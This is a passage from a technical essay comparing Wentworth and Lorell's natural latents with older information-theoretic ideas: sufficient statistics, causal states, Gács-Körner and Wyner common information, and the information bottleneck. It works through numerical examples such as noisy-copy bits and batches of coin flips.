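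However, the equivalence no longer holds once errors are allowed. The best latent found so far for the noisy-copy pair is the hidden bit, which isn't a statistic because it isn't a function of X1 or X2.

The two batches of 1,000 coin flips show that the gap can also be large in the other direction. The minimal sufficient statistic of the first batch for the second is the first batch's number of heads, which mediates perfectly and has almost 10 bits of entropy when all biases are equally likely. But it is a bad latent by the redundancy condition, because the two batches produce the same number of heads only about 3% of the time, and knowing the second count leaves roughly 6 bits of uncertainty about the first. The majority result is almost perfectly redundant, but conditioning on it leaves nearly 3 bits of mutual information between the batches. The number of heads rounded to the nearest hundred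 would fall in between. Lehmann and Scheffé's theory cannot express this trade-off, because it classifies a statistic only as sufficient or not sufficient.

### Causal states

The **causal state**, from computational mechanics, is an even closer precursor to the natural latent than the textbook statistic. James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded computational mechanics in 1989 as a theory of how much structure a random process contains. They put two pasts of a process into the same causal state when both lead to the same distribution over futures. The causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future.

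Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that the causal states predict the future as well as the entire past, that they are a function of any other summary of the past that predicts equally well, and that they are unique up to relabelling. These are the properties one would want from a theory of natural summaries, and computational mechanics had them, for prediction in time, two decades before Wentworth's project.

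For example, suppose that in a stream of 0s and 1s, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. Only the last symbol matters for predicting what comes next, so there are two causal states. The last symbol is a 1 two thirds of the time, so the causal state has 0.92 bits of entropy. But the past and the future share only 0.25 bits of information, so someone who sees only the future still has 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the state that produced it.

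If the past and the future are the two observables, the causal state always satisfies mediation, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the future is known. Crutchfield and two colleagues named this quantity crypticity in 2009, in a study that compared the causal states of a process with those of the same process run backwards. An exact natural latent exists between past and future only if the crypticity is zero. The crypticity is zero for a stream that strictly alternates between 0 and 1, because either the past or the future reveals the phase.

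One of Wentworth's readers remarked that natural latents generalize causal states. They do in the sense that the observables can be any set of variables, with no direction of time and no special role for prediction. But when the observables are a past and a future, every exact natural latent is a causal state, while a causal state need not be a natural latent.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

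None of this makes a minimal sufficient statistic small. In the 1930s Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois independently worked out when it is. The setting is a series of independent measurements from one distribution with unknown parameter Θ. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth gives the theorem as follows. A sufficient statistic of fixed dimension exists, however many measurements one takes, if and only if the distribution has the form

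P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ)·Σ g(X_i) ) · Π h(X_i).

Here f and g are fixed-length lists of numbers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call distributions of this form exponential families. For the normal distribution, g(x) = (x, x²), so one needs to keep only the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares, however many measurements there are.

The original theorem has conditions that Wentworth's statement leaves out. *KPD is a weak obstruction* includes the main one, that the range of possible values must not vary with the parameter. A commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* noted the omission and gave a counterexample. If measurements are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is a single-number sufficient statistic, yet the distribution is not an exponential family. The theorem also needs some smoothness condition, because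 otherwise a single real number can store a thousand others by interleaving their digits, which makes the dimension of a statistic meaningless.

Wentworth's generalization replaces the assumption that the measurements are independent with the assumption that each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a statistic with D numbers, far fewer than there are variables, is sufficient for Θ, then the distribution has exponential form except for a limited number of terms, which can have any form. For example, suppose each hourly temperature reading equals the last plus normally distributed noise of unknown variance. The readings are far from independent, but given the first one, the sum of the squared hourly changes is sufficient for the variance.

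This goes beyond the 1930s theorem, but it isn't clear that it goes beyond all later work, since statisticians were publishing generalizations by 1963. What Wentworth wanted to do with the theorem also has a precedent in the case of gases. Shalizi's notebook page *Sufficient Statistics* describes a 1962 paper in which Benoit Mandelbrot treated quantities such as a system's energy as sufficient statistics for quantities such as its temperature. Mandelbrot derived the exponential law of statistical mechanics from the requirement that the sufficient statistics have a finite dimension. Shalizi considers the paper a real contribution to the foundations of the subject.

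Wentworth hoped to show that abstractions in general take this form. A computer could then store an abstraction as a short list of features with a weight for each, instead of a whole probability distribution. He planned to apply the generalized theorem to his resampling procedure, with the original values as Θ, the resampled values as the data, and the surviving information as the small sufficient statistic. This requires the resampled variables to break up into local terms, given the original values, and the proof of that step failed. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* advises readers that they may want to give this whole line of work a lower priority.

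Soares's criticism that the theorem assumes the existence of a small summary would apply even if the proof had worked, because a small Θ does not guarantee a small statistic. For example, suppose measurements come from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and only its centre is unknown. Θ is then a single number, and the measurements are independent given Θ. But the minimal sufficient statistic is the full sorted list of measurements, so 1,000 measurements need 1,000 numbers. In his exchange with Soares, Wentworth conceded that he had kept confusing a small Θ with a small statistic.

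The example also suggests that natural latents need the theorem less than Wentworth once hoped. The median of 1,000 Cauchy measurements is as informative about the centre as an ideal analysis of about 810 of them, a loss of about 0.15 bits. Two large batches with the same unknown centre would therefore agree closely on one number even though neither has a small sufficient statistic, and only an approximate theory can use this agreement.

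### Infinite limits and the size of summaries

Lang, Chan and Jenner objected that the telephone theorem concerns a limit that no real abstraction reaches. The rotational speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise, and by the heat death of the universe it is certainly gone. Taken literally, the theorem excludes one of Wentworth's favourite examples of an abstraction. It also leaves open whether levels of description at ordinary distances are clearly separate or blend gradually into one another.

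Soares found a similar problem with a theorem about resampling. He constructed an example in which the mutual information for infinitely many variables was not the limit of its values for larger and larger finite sets, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. Physicists normally justify taking a limit by using the result as an approximation for a large finite system, but a result of this sort can't be used that way.

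Wentworth, who accepted the objection entirely, said that finite approximations had already been a major focus of his for a couple of months.

A crude finite version of the telephone theorem follows from counting. If a 10-bit message passes through 1,000 layers, the losses add up to at most 10 bits, so at least one layer loses no more than 0.01 bits. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* sketches a similar result that Wentworth told the reviewers about, which doesn't need a chain. Take n variables that carry information about a target Y, and remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so for any ε above H(Y)/n, some step must lose less than ε. Removing any other remaining variable at that step would also lose less than ε, so what the variables still reveal about Y is redundant among them.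 The hope is that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. But losses can also be small because little information is left, as in the noisy-copy chain after ten copies.

The other objection is that the telephone theorem does not limit the dimension of the summary P(X0 | X_t), as Lang, Chan and Jenner point out. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to think that distant parts of a system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary. If every layer is a perfect copy of the one before, the theorem holds and the summary is as large as the message. Even when information is lost between layers, the minimal sufficient statistic doesn't necessarily shrink. After ten noisy copies it is still a full bit in size, though it carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information about the original.

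Wentworth conceded this too, and said he had been overexcited when he made the claim. He said his experience of physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, which in hindsight was arguably not true in general.

His later work with Lorell removes the infinite limit but does not restrict how large a natural latent can be. For example, if two computers hold the same million-bit file and otherwise have nothing in common, the whole file is an exact natural latent.

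## Comparison with common information

In the 1970s information theorists produced two measures of how much a pair of variables have in common, each matching one half of the definition of a natural latent. Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that either observable alone determines, which is the redundancy condition. Aaron Wyner looked for the variable that makes the observables conditionally independent while carrying the least information about them, which is the mediation condition. Others later worked out when a single variable can satisfy both conditions, and then how far any variable must fall short when none can. These precedents go further than those in the theory of sufficient statistics because some of them cover approximation errors.

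### Two measures from the 1970s

Suppose one person sees a long series of independent draws of X1 and another sees the matching draws of X2. Without talking to each other, each calculates a string of bits, and the two strings must almost certainly be the same. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest number of bits per draw that they can produce this way. Gács and Körner proved in 1973 that long series give no advantage, so that

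C_GK(X1;X2) = max H(Q), over all Q with H(Q|X1) = H(Q|X2) = 0.

The constraint is the exact redundancy condition, and the maximum picks out the largest redundant latent.

You can find it by listing the possible values of X1 in one column and those of X2 in another, then drawing a line between any two values that can occur together. The lines connect the values into separate blocks. Anyone who sees X1 or X2 knows the block. The two people can't agree with certainty on anything finer, because their answers must match along every line and so must be the same throughout a block. Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a 1974 manuscript published unchanged, write J for the block label, so C_GK = H(J).

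The shared-bit pair has two equally likely blocks, one for each value of B, so C_GK is 1 bit. In the noisy-copy pair all four combinations can occur, which leaves one block and a common information of 0. It would still be 0 if the copy went wrong once in a million times, because the measure depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how likely they are. Hans Witsenhausen strengthened this result in 1975. His bound implies that if each person must output one fair bit after seeing any number of draws of the noisy-copy pair, they will disagree at least 10% of the time, which is the rate they would get by each outputting their bit from the first draw.

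Several people found this structure independently. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) counts at least four early versions, including one in a short note by Claude Shannon and one by the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann used the blocks to define common knowledge, which is what two people both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. His version is the closest of the four to Wentworth's question, because his variables stand for what two agents know about the world.

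Wyner's measure, from 1975, starts from the opposite task. Two people in separate rooms, each with a private source of randomness, have to produce draws of X1 and X2 with the right joint distribution. They will need some random bits in common, and Wyner asked for the smallest number per draw. The answer is

C_W(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;W), over all W that make X1 and X2 independent.

Here W must exactly mediate between X1 and X2. For the noisy-copy pair, the best W is the hidden bit C, of which X1 and X2 are noisy copies. Seeing both X1 and X2 leaves 0.13 bits of uncertainty about C, so C shares 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 bits of information with the pair.

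The mutual information always lies between the two measures. In the last row of the table, which combines the two running examples, X1 and X2 share a bit B, and each also contains one member of a noisy-copy pair.

| Pair | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-bit pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Noisy-copy pair | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | none |
| Both together | 1 | 1.53 | 1.87 | none |

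*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) remarks that the Gács–Körner measure is 0 in most cases, and that the exception is pairs made up of a shared part and independent remainders. The exception is slightly wider, because the combined pair has dependent remainders and its Gács–Körner measure is still 1 bit.

Wyner thought that he had found the right notion of common information and that Gács and Körner had not. Ahlswede and Körner objected that common information should not exceed the mutual information, as Wyner's quantity does, and proposed calling his quantity "indecomposable entropy" instead. They also thought it meaningless to ask which notion is right, because each depends on how one connects the encoders and decoders. Natural latents offer a way to choose, since an agent who wants a concept that other agents share needs the properties behind both notions.

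The gap between the measures also grows with the number of observables. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that adding a variable can never raise the Gács–Körner measure or lower Wyner's. Exact natural latents therefore become harder to find as more observables have to share them.

### When the two measures agree

Ahlswede and Körner proved that Wyner's measure equals the mutual information exactly when the Gács–Körner measure does, a fact they called somewhat surprising. One can see why from an identity that holds for any latent Λ:

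I(X1,X2;Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1).

The left-hand side is the quantity that Wyner's common information minimizes over choices of Λ. The subtracted term is the mediation error. The last two terms measure the information each observable adds about Λ given the other. If Λ mediates exactly, the subtracted term is zero, and the left-hand side exceeds the mutual information between the observables by the sum of the last two terms.

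Suppose that Wyner's measure equals the mutual information between the observables. Then both of those terms are zero for the mediator with the least information about the observables, so x1 alone, x2 alone, and the two together all give the same probabilities for Λ. Values joined by a line must therefore give the same probabilities, and so must all the values in a block. Λ then depends on the observables only through J, so its information about them is at most H(J). That information equals the mutual information between the observables, which can't be less than H(J), so the mutual information equals H(J).

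Conversely, suppose H(J) equals the mutual information. Because J is a function of each observable, I(X1;X2) = H(J) + I(X1;X2|J). The last term is then zero, so J is a mediator whose entropy equals the mutual information.

All three quantities are equal exactly when X1 and X2 are independent given their common part J. Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent to exist is that X1 and X2 are independent given some constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2). The two conditions are equivalent because J is the most detailed such constraint, and if X1 and X2 are independent given any such constraint, they are also independent given J. When the condition holds, J is the exact natural latent, and its entropy equals the mutual information.

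For two observables and no error, the complaint that natural latents restate older work is right about both the definition and the existence condition. The older result is well known, and *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) calls it "celebrated". Wentworth and Lorell present their version as intuition for the approximate case and don't claim to have discovered the result.

### A mediator determines every redundant latent

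The central theorem of the 2025 paper is that if Λ mediates between the observables and R is a redundant latent, then Λ determines R. In the exact case, R = f1(X1) = f2(X2), and X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so R is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so R is fixed once Λ is known.

With errors, the chain rule for mutual information does the work. First split the uncertainty about R that remains after learning Λ:

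H(R|Λ) = H(R|X1,Λ) + I(R;X1|Λ).

The information that X1 gives about R is at most what it gives about R and X2 together, and the chain rule splits that in turn:

I(R;X1|Λ) ≤ I(R,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(R;X1|X2,Λ).

The final term is at most H(R|X2,Λ), because nothing can reveal more about R than there is left to know. Dropping Λ from the conditions can only increase an entropy, so

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

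The right-hand side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of R. In the noisy-copy pair, with R = X1 and Λ the hidden bit, the uncertainty about X1 given the hidden bit is 0.30 bits, which is below the bound of 0 + 0 + 0.47 = 0.47 bits. With more than two observables, the theorem follows from any two of them.

Without Λ, the inequality becomes H(R) ≤ I(X1;X2) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2), which is already well known among people who study common information. It implies that two nearly independent variables can't both nearly determine anything with much entropy. Since it holds for any distribution, it holds for the distribution of R, X1 and X2 given each value of Λ, and averaging over those values gives Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. So the approximate version is also a standard lemma, with conditioning on Λ added. The older papers use the lemma to bound how much two people can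 extract from correlated sources, while Wentworth and Lorell use it to compare two latents. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* adds that the same derivation works, with small changes, for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The theorem then applies to particular objects, without a probability distribution over them.

The double Markov lemma is the step in Ahlswede and Körner's argument which shows that a latent satisfying the two redundancy requirements depends on the observables only through J. People sometimes suggest it as the precedent, but it is a different result and involves no mediator. It does settle another question about natural latents, discussed below.

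Wentworth and Lorell draw three corollaries. Any mediator determines a natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator. A natural latent determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, and with an error of ε in each condition, each latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. Their theorem about translation between agents depends on the first corollary.

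"Smallest" is a stronger condition here than in Wyner's work, because every other mediator must determine the smallest one. Wyner's variable, the mediator that shares the least information with the original variables, always exists when those variables have finitely many values, but other mediators need not determine it. In the noisy-copy pair, X1 is a mediator, yet it leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. If one agent used Wyner's variable as a concept, another agent's concepts would not be guaranteed to contain it, so minimizing shared information does not replace the redundancy condition.

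### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with the coin of unknown bias and its two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly. The majority result of the first batch has a redundancy error of 0 for that batch, which determines it, and 0.058 bits for the second. Counting the larger error twice, they conclude that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and they set improving this bound to 0.058 as an exercise. The inequality above gives 0.058 directly because one of the redundancy errors is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

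The Gács–Körner common information is 0 in this example, however many flips there are, because any number of heads in one batch can occur with any number in the other, so there is only one block. But the batches share about 3.9 bits, and intuitively what they share is the bias of the coin. A theory that covers only exact redundancy would leave out the bias, and would leave out the temperature of a gas for the same reason.

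The majority result mediates between the two batches of flips too poorly to count as a natural latent. The bias fails the entropy version of redundancy outright, because it is a real number with infinitely many digits and no finite batch determines it. A fairer test is how much information the first batch adds about the bias once the second is known. It adds about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate. With a million flips in each batch, the information the batches share grows to about 8.9 bits, but the redundancy error stays at about half a bit.

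A natural latent therefore nearly exists, with an error that is small relative to the information shared, but the error in bits does not shrink to zero. Rounding the bias to fewer digits makes it more redundant but a worse mediator. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition that two batches of 500 die rolls give approximately the same estimate of the die's bias is right about the leading digits. The error always comes from the last digit or so that the data can resolve.

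They also advise readers to pool the data into two large batches rather than treat every roll as an observable, because their error bounds grow with the number of observables. Pooling helps here because all the flips depend on one bias. It doesn't help with independent draws of the noisy-copy pair, where the errors grow in proportion to the shared information.

### From resampling to minimal latents

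Wentworth first defined redundant information as whatever is preserved when each variable is repeatedly resampled given the others, rather than starting from either measure of common information.

For two observables, that procedure finds the Gács–Körner common part. Each redraw of X1 or X2 gives a value that can occur with the current value of the other variable, so the pair never leaves its block, and eventually only the block label is preserved. Ahlswede and Körner define J in almost the same way, by splitting the table of probabilities of X1 given X2 into sets of values that a random process with those probabilities cannot leave. With more observables the procedures differ, because resampling one variable at a time also preserves information shared by only two of the variables.

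Wentworth then approached the problem from the agent's side. An agent that explains the observables with a latent wants a mediator, and he defined a minimal latent as a mediator whose information about the observables is also present in every other mediator. This definition implies redundancy. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so any information a minimal latent carries about the observables must be present in both. The two approaches give the same result, which Wentworth took as some of his best mathematical evidence that he was on the right track. The agreement is less striking given that Gács and Körner's variable and Wyner's variable coincide in the exact case.

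Minimal latents often don't exist, and the noisy-copy pair has none. Wentworth first tried to fix this weakness in the definition for systems of infinitely many variables, by requiring only most of them to be independent. Natural latents replaced this approach by allowing an error in each condition, which works for two variables as well as for very large systems.

Partial information decomposition is another possible source for a definition of redundancy. It divides the information that X1 and X2 provide about a target Y into the part available from either variable, the part available from only one, and the part available only from the two together. If X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Y records whether they differ, neither alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is of the last kind. Natural latents have no target, so the nearest equivalent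 is to use the pair (X1, X2) as the target and ask how much information about it is available from either variable.

Researchers disagree about how much information two variables share. Those who build on Gács and Körner's variable, which *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* examines, get 0 for the noisy-copy pair. Others require the answer to be the mutual information, 0.53 bits, but this causes a problem with three variables. Suppose two bits are fair and independent, and a third records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no two should share anything, and each should contribute one bit of its own. That totals three bits, but the three variables together contain only two.

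Wentworth set the approach aside because he doubted that small systems allow a good definition of redundancy, and the example supports that doubt. His later theory avoids the difficulty by not assigning an amount of redundancy to every distribution. Where its conditions fail badly, as they do for the three bits, the theory implies only that no natural latent exists, even approximately.

### Latents that contain noise

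Natural latents have a stochastic and a deterministic version. In the stochastic version, redundancy means that either observable gives nearly as much information about the latent as both do together, so the errors are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). The deterministic version uses the entropy condition, with errors H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2). Each entropy error is the corresponding stochastic error plus H(Λ|X1,X2), the noise left in the latent when both observables are known. For the hidden bit in the noisy-copy pair, the entropy error of 0.30 bits is 0.17 bits of stochastic error plus 0.13 bits of noise.

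The three errors of a stochastic natural latent, I(Λ;X2|X1), I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(X1;X2|Λ), had been studied together for years before Wentworth wrote about natural latents. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) defines the "region of tension" of two variables, which contains every combination of these errors that some Λ can achieve, along with any worse combination. *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) describes the region as a measure of how far two variables are from being resolvable into a shared part and independent remainders. Cryptographers use the region to show that two people can't securely generate certain correlated data from other correlated data.

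The region also has a concrete meaning. Suppose the two people who must agree on a string have a helper who sees both series of draws and can send each of them private messages. For the noisy-copy pair, the helper could tell the second person which bits were flipped, using 0.47 bits per draw. Both would then know X1, and given X1 their data would be independent. Helping them both towards the hidden bit takes fewer bits per draw, 0.17 each or 0.34 in total.

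Both older measures appear on the edge of the region. With no redundancy error, the mediation error is at least the mutual information minus the Gács–Körner measure, a difference of 0.53 bits for the noisy-copy pair. With no mediation error, the redundancy errors sum to at least Wyner's measure minus the mutual information, or 0.34 bits for the same pair. An exact natural latent exists when the region includes the point where all three errors are zero. This work is a closer precedent for approximate natural latents than the work of Gács and Körner or Wyner.

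The entropy version has no such existing theory, but Wentworth and Lorell prefer it because its guarantees are cleaner. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, since one only needs to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger. In the exact case, this follows from the double Markov lemma. A stochastic latent with no redundancy error depends on the observables only through J, so if it mediates, J does too.

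The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty in April 2025 and closed it in August with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that the errors grow by at most a factor of 9. While trying to improve the bound, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one step could make the errors grow without limit, which invalidated the proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they searched numerically for counterexamples to the claim itself, and the largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic error that they trusted was about 1.82.

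They also tried to prove the claim by using trivial latents to bound the deterministic error from above. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2), and a copy of one observable has a total error of H(X1|X2) or H(X2|X1), so the best latent's error is at most the smallest of the three. They hoped to show that the stochastic error is never far below this bound. A reader pointed out an obstacle, in effect the shared-bit pair, where all three quantities are 1 bit and B has no error.

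Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic function of them has a total error of at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. The proof gave C = 1771. Commenters soon reported machine-checked improvements to 698 and then 96, and another reported that C must be at least 1.948.

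A computer check shows that the proof is valid, but not that the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture. One commenter had written his own formal statement beforehand, without AI, and confirmed that Lorell's proof carries over to it. So the result is probably sound, though Lorell did not explain it in prose and nobody yet seems to know why it is true.

The theorem is a weak tool for now because its constant is so large. The hidden bit in the noisy-copy pair has a total stochastic error of 0.34 bits, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 33 bits. A constant latent has an error of only 0.53 bits. The theorem is useful only when the stochastic errors are tiny compared with the shared information, so it doesn't help with the coin either.

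One commenter on Lorell's post would have preferred a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy error grows. Another commenter posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5, and the first commenter agreed that the stronger version is false. The counterexample uses the noisy-copy pair and a latent that shows X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. This latent's mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below a constant's 0.531, and its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates as well can't be constant, and every non-constant one has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits. The proved theorem avoids this problem by adding the two errors together, since the constant's total of 0.531 bits is almost the same as the noisy latent's 0.530.

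## Comparison with the information bottleneck

A minimal sufficient statistic keeps everything relevant, and the Gács–Körner common part keeps only what can be determined exactly from either observable alone. Neither allows a small loss of relevant information in exchange for a much smaller summary. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, allows this exchange by weighing relevant information against the size of the summary. It balances the same errors as the theory of natural latents. Tishby later claimed that deep neural networks come to compress their inputs in this way.

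### The trade-off curve

Suppose someone wants to compress a variable X into a summary T, and cares only about what T reveals about a second variable Y, the target. They make T from X alone, possibly with some added randomness, so Y → X → T is a Markov chain. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek choose the T that minimizes

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

The first term is the size of the summary, measured by the information it keeps about X. The number β is the most bits of size we would add to gain one more bit about the target Y. If we plot the most information about Y that a summary can carry against its size, the curve rises from zero, gradually becomes less steep, and flattens out at I(X;Y). Each β corresponds to the point where the slope of the curve is 1/β, so a larger β gives a larger summary.

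The best summary satisfies an equation that shows how the compression works:

p(t|x) = p(t)·exp( −β·D( P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|t) ) ) / Z(x,β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A value x goes mostly to those summary values t whose predictions about Y resemble its own. When β is small, the assignment is loose, and values of X with rather different predictions share a t. As β grows it hardens, until only values with identical predictions are grouped together, which is the grouping that defines the minimal sufficient statistic.

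When X and Y are discrete, a function T of X is a minimal sufficient statistic for Y if and only if it has the smallest I(X;T) of all the functions that keep as much information about Y as possible. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, credit this result to Ohad Shamir, Sivan Sabato and Tishby. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, the bottleneck relaxes this by allowing T to be random and to lose some of the information about Y.

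The information bottleneck's link to minimal sufficient statistics is weaker for continuous variables. A continuous, non-constant function of a continuous X has infinite mutual information with X, so minimizing that information doesn't distinguish a minimal sufficient statistic of this kind from X itself. Natural latents have a similar problem with real-valued latents such as the bias of a coin.

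Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that Hans Witsenhausen and Wyner studied an equivalent optimization problem in 1975, before the information bottleneck had its name, to simplify the proof of Gács and Körner's result on common information.

### The two running examples

For the shared-bit pair, let X be X1 and let the target Y be X2. Armstrong (2026) proves in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* that replacing X with any sufficient statistic for the target leaves the whole curve unchanged, because every bit that T keeps about the discarded part adds a bit to its size and nothing to its relevance. We can therefore replace X1 with B. The private bit of X2 is independent of X1, so T contains no information about it, and the objective becomes (1 − β)·I(T;B).

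The best T is a constant if β is below 1 and B if β is above 1. When β is exactly 1, both are optimal, and so is a T that equals B half the time and is otherwise blank. The curve is a straight line up to one bit and then flat.

For the noisy-copy pair, let T be a copy of X1 that is wrong with probability δ, which makes it differ from X2 with probability 0.1 + 0.8δ. An inequality that Wyner and Jacob Ziv proved in 1973 implies that no other kind of summary does better. The best δ depends on the price:

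| β | Chance that T differs from X1 | Bits about X1 | Bits about X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% (T is pure noise) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The best T carries no information about X1 until β exceeds 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56. The correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.8, so a T that is weakly correlated with X1 has 0.8 times that correlation with X2. For weak correlations, information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so each bit about X1 brings 0.64 bits about X2. Keeping that information is worthwhile only if 0.64β is more than 1. Above the threshold, T carries steadily more information about X1 as β increases, but it doesn't become an exact copy of X1 at any finite β.

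Jointly normal variables behave similarly, except that there can be several thresholds. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the known solution, in which T is a set of weighted sums of the components of X, with noise added. As β rises, the information in T grows smoothly, but the number of sums increases by one at each critical value of β. This partly matches claim 1b, that the pool of abstractions is roughly discrete, because the number of sums is discrete but the precision with which T records each one varies continuously.

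### The natural latent errors inside the bottleneck

The summary T can be judged as a stochastic natural latent. Because the bottleneck makes T from X1 alone, X2 adds nothing about T to someone who knows X1, and the redundancy error I(T;X2|X1) is zero. The chain rule gives the other two errors:

I(T;X1|X2) = I(X1;T) − I(T;X2)

I(X1;X2|T) = I(X1;X2) − I(T;X2)

Substituting these into the bottleneck's objective gives

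I(X1;T) − β·I(T;X2) = I(T;X1|X2) + (β − 1)·I(X1;X2|T) − (β − 1)·I(X1;X2).

The last term doesn't depend on T, so minimizing the bottleneck objective is the same as minimizing the remaining redundancy error plus β − 1 times the mediation error. In the region of tension, the bottleneck curve is the edge where one redundancy error is zero.

This explains why the shared-bit pair has a simple solution. If an exact natural latent exists, it makes both errors zero, so it is a solution for every β above 1. Any other solution is the natural latent with irrelevant noise added, and the choice of target observable doesn't matter. When no exact natural latent exists, the two theories differ in several ways.

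First, the bottleneck's solution depends on β. For the noisy-copy pair, every β above 1.56 gives a different T, and the method provides no reason to prefer one. A natural latent is unique up to relabelling, or nearly so when its errors are small, but only because distributions that would allow many answers have no natural latent.

The result also depends on which variable is the target. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it that is blank half the time. With X2 as the target and a very high β, the bottleneck keeps all of X1, or 1 bit. With X1 as the target, it keeps all of X2, or 1.5 bits, because a blank, a 0 and a 1 lead to three different predictions of X1.

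Randomness is also a problem for anyone who hopes that two agents will share a concept, because the agents can solve the same problem optimally and still end up with different variables. If two agents both observe X1 in the noisy-copy pair, want to predict X2, and choose β = 2, each ends up with a copy of X1 that is wrong 5.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, the copies disagree about 10% of the time, and each agent has 0.48 bits of uncertainty about the other's summary.

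Finally, the bottleneck requires a target. Armstrong stresses that calling a summary sufficient is incomplete without naming the task, and a summary that suits one target can fail for another. Natural latents have no target, but the difference is smaller than it seems, because they depend on the division into observables and each observable in effect serves as a target for the other. Still, a division into chunks of space is easier to agree on than a purpose, which is an advantage for a theory about many kinds of minds.

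### The deterministic and multivariate versions

The bottleneck has many variants, including a causal one that measures how much information T carries about the effects of interventions. Two others are especially similar to natural latents.

DJ Strouse and David Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck, from 2016, replaces I(X;T) with the entropy H(T). The randomness in T now counts towards its size, and the best T is always a function of X. For a function of X1, the redundancy error I(T;X1|X2) equals H(T|X2), so the method minimizes

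H(T|X2) + (β − 1)·I(X1;X2|T).

These are the errors in Wentworth and Lorell's preferred, deterministic definition, with H(T|X1) fixed at zero. Lang, Chan and Jenner called this version similar in motivation to Wentworth's work, and the two are also similar algebraically.

In the shared-bit pair the method again selects B for any β above 1. In the noisy-copy pair the only functions of X1 are a constant and X1 itself, and the method selects the constant when β is below 1/0.53 ≈ 1.88 and X1 when β is above it. It can't find the hidden bit, because that bit is not a function of X1.

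The two batches of 1,000 coin flips are a better test because there are many possible functions. The majority result in the first batch has 1 bit of entropy and gives 0.94 bits of information about the second batch, so it beats a constant once β passes about 1.06. Once β is a little over 3, the full number of heads beats the majority result, despite having ten times the entropy. At these values of β, groupings that are coarser than the full count but finer than the majority result do better than the full count. The deterministic bottleneck can therefore express the choice between a coarse, redundant summary and a fine, mediating one, which the theory of sufficient statistics cannot.

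Nir Friedman, Ori Mosenzon, Noam Slonim and Tishby published the multivariate information bottleneck in 2001. They describe a problem with two Bayes nets, which are diagrams of which variables depend directly on which. The first diagram shows which variables T summarizes, and the second shows the independences that T should bring about. If T summarizes both observables and the second diagram is X1 ← T → X2, one form of their objective is, apart from a constant,

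I(X1,X2;T) + γ·I(X1;X2|T).

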